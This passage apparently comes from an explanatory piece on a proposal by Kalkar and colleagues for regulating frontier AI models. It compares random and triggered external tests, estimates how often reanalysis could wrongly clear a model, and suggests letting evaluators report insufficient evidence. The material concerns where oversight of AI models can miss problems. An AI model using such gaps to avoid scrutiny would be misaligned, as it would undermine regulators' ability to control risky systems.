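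Random tests also show how often reanalysis wrongly clears a model, which triggered tests can't do because they cover only models that already looked suspicious. But at two tests a year, it would take years to learn much. Even if ten tests over five years found no problem that reanalysis had missed, reanalysis could still be missing a problem in up to 26% of the models it cleared, at 95% confidence.

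Sometimes a submission will meet a trigger, but no outsider will have the time, access or skill to test the model. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should be free to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. The regulator would then have to decide using the estimate it has. In the example, it should require safeguards if the chance that the model is over the threshold is above one in six, and lift the requirement if a later test shows that the model doesn't need them.
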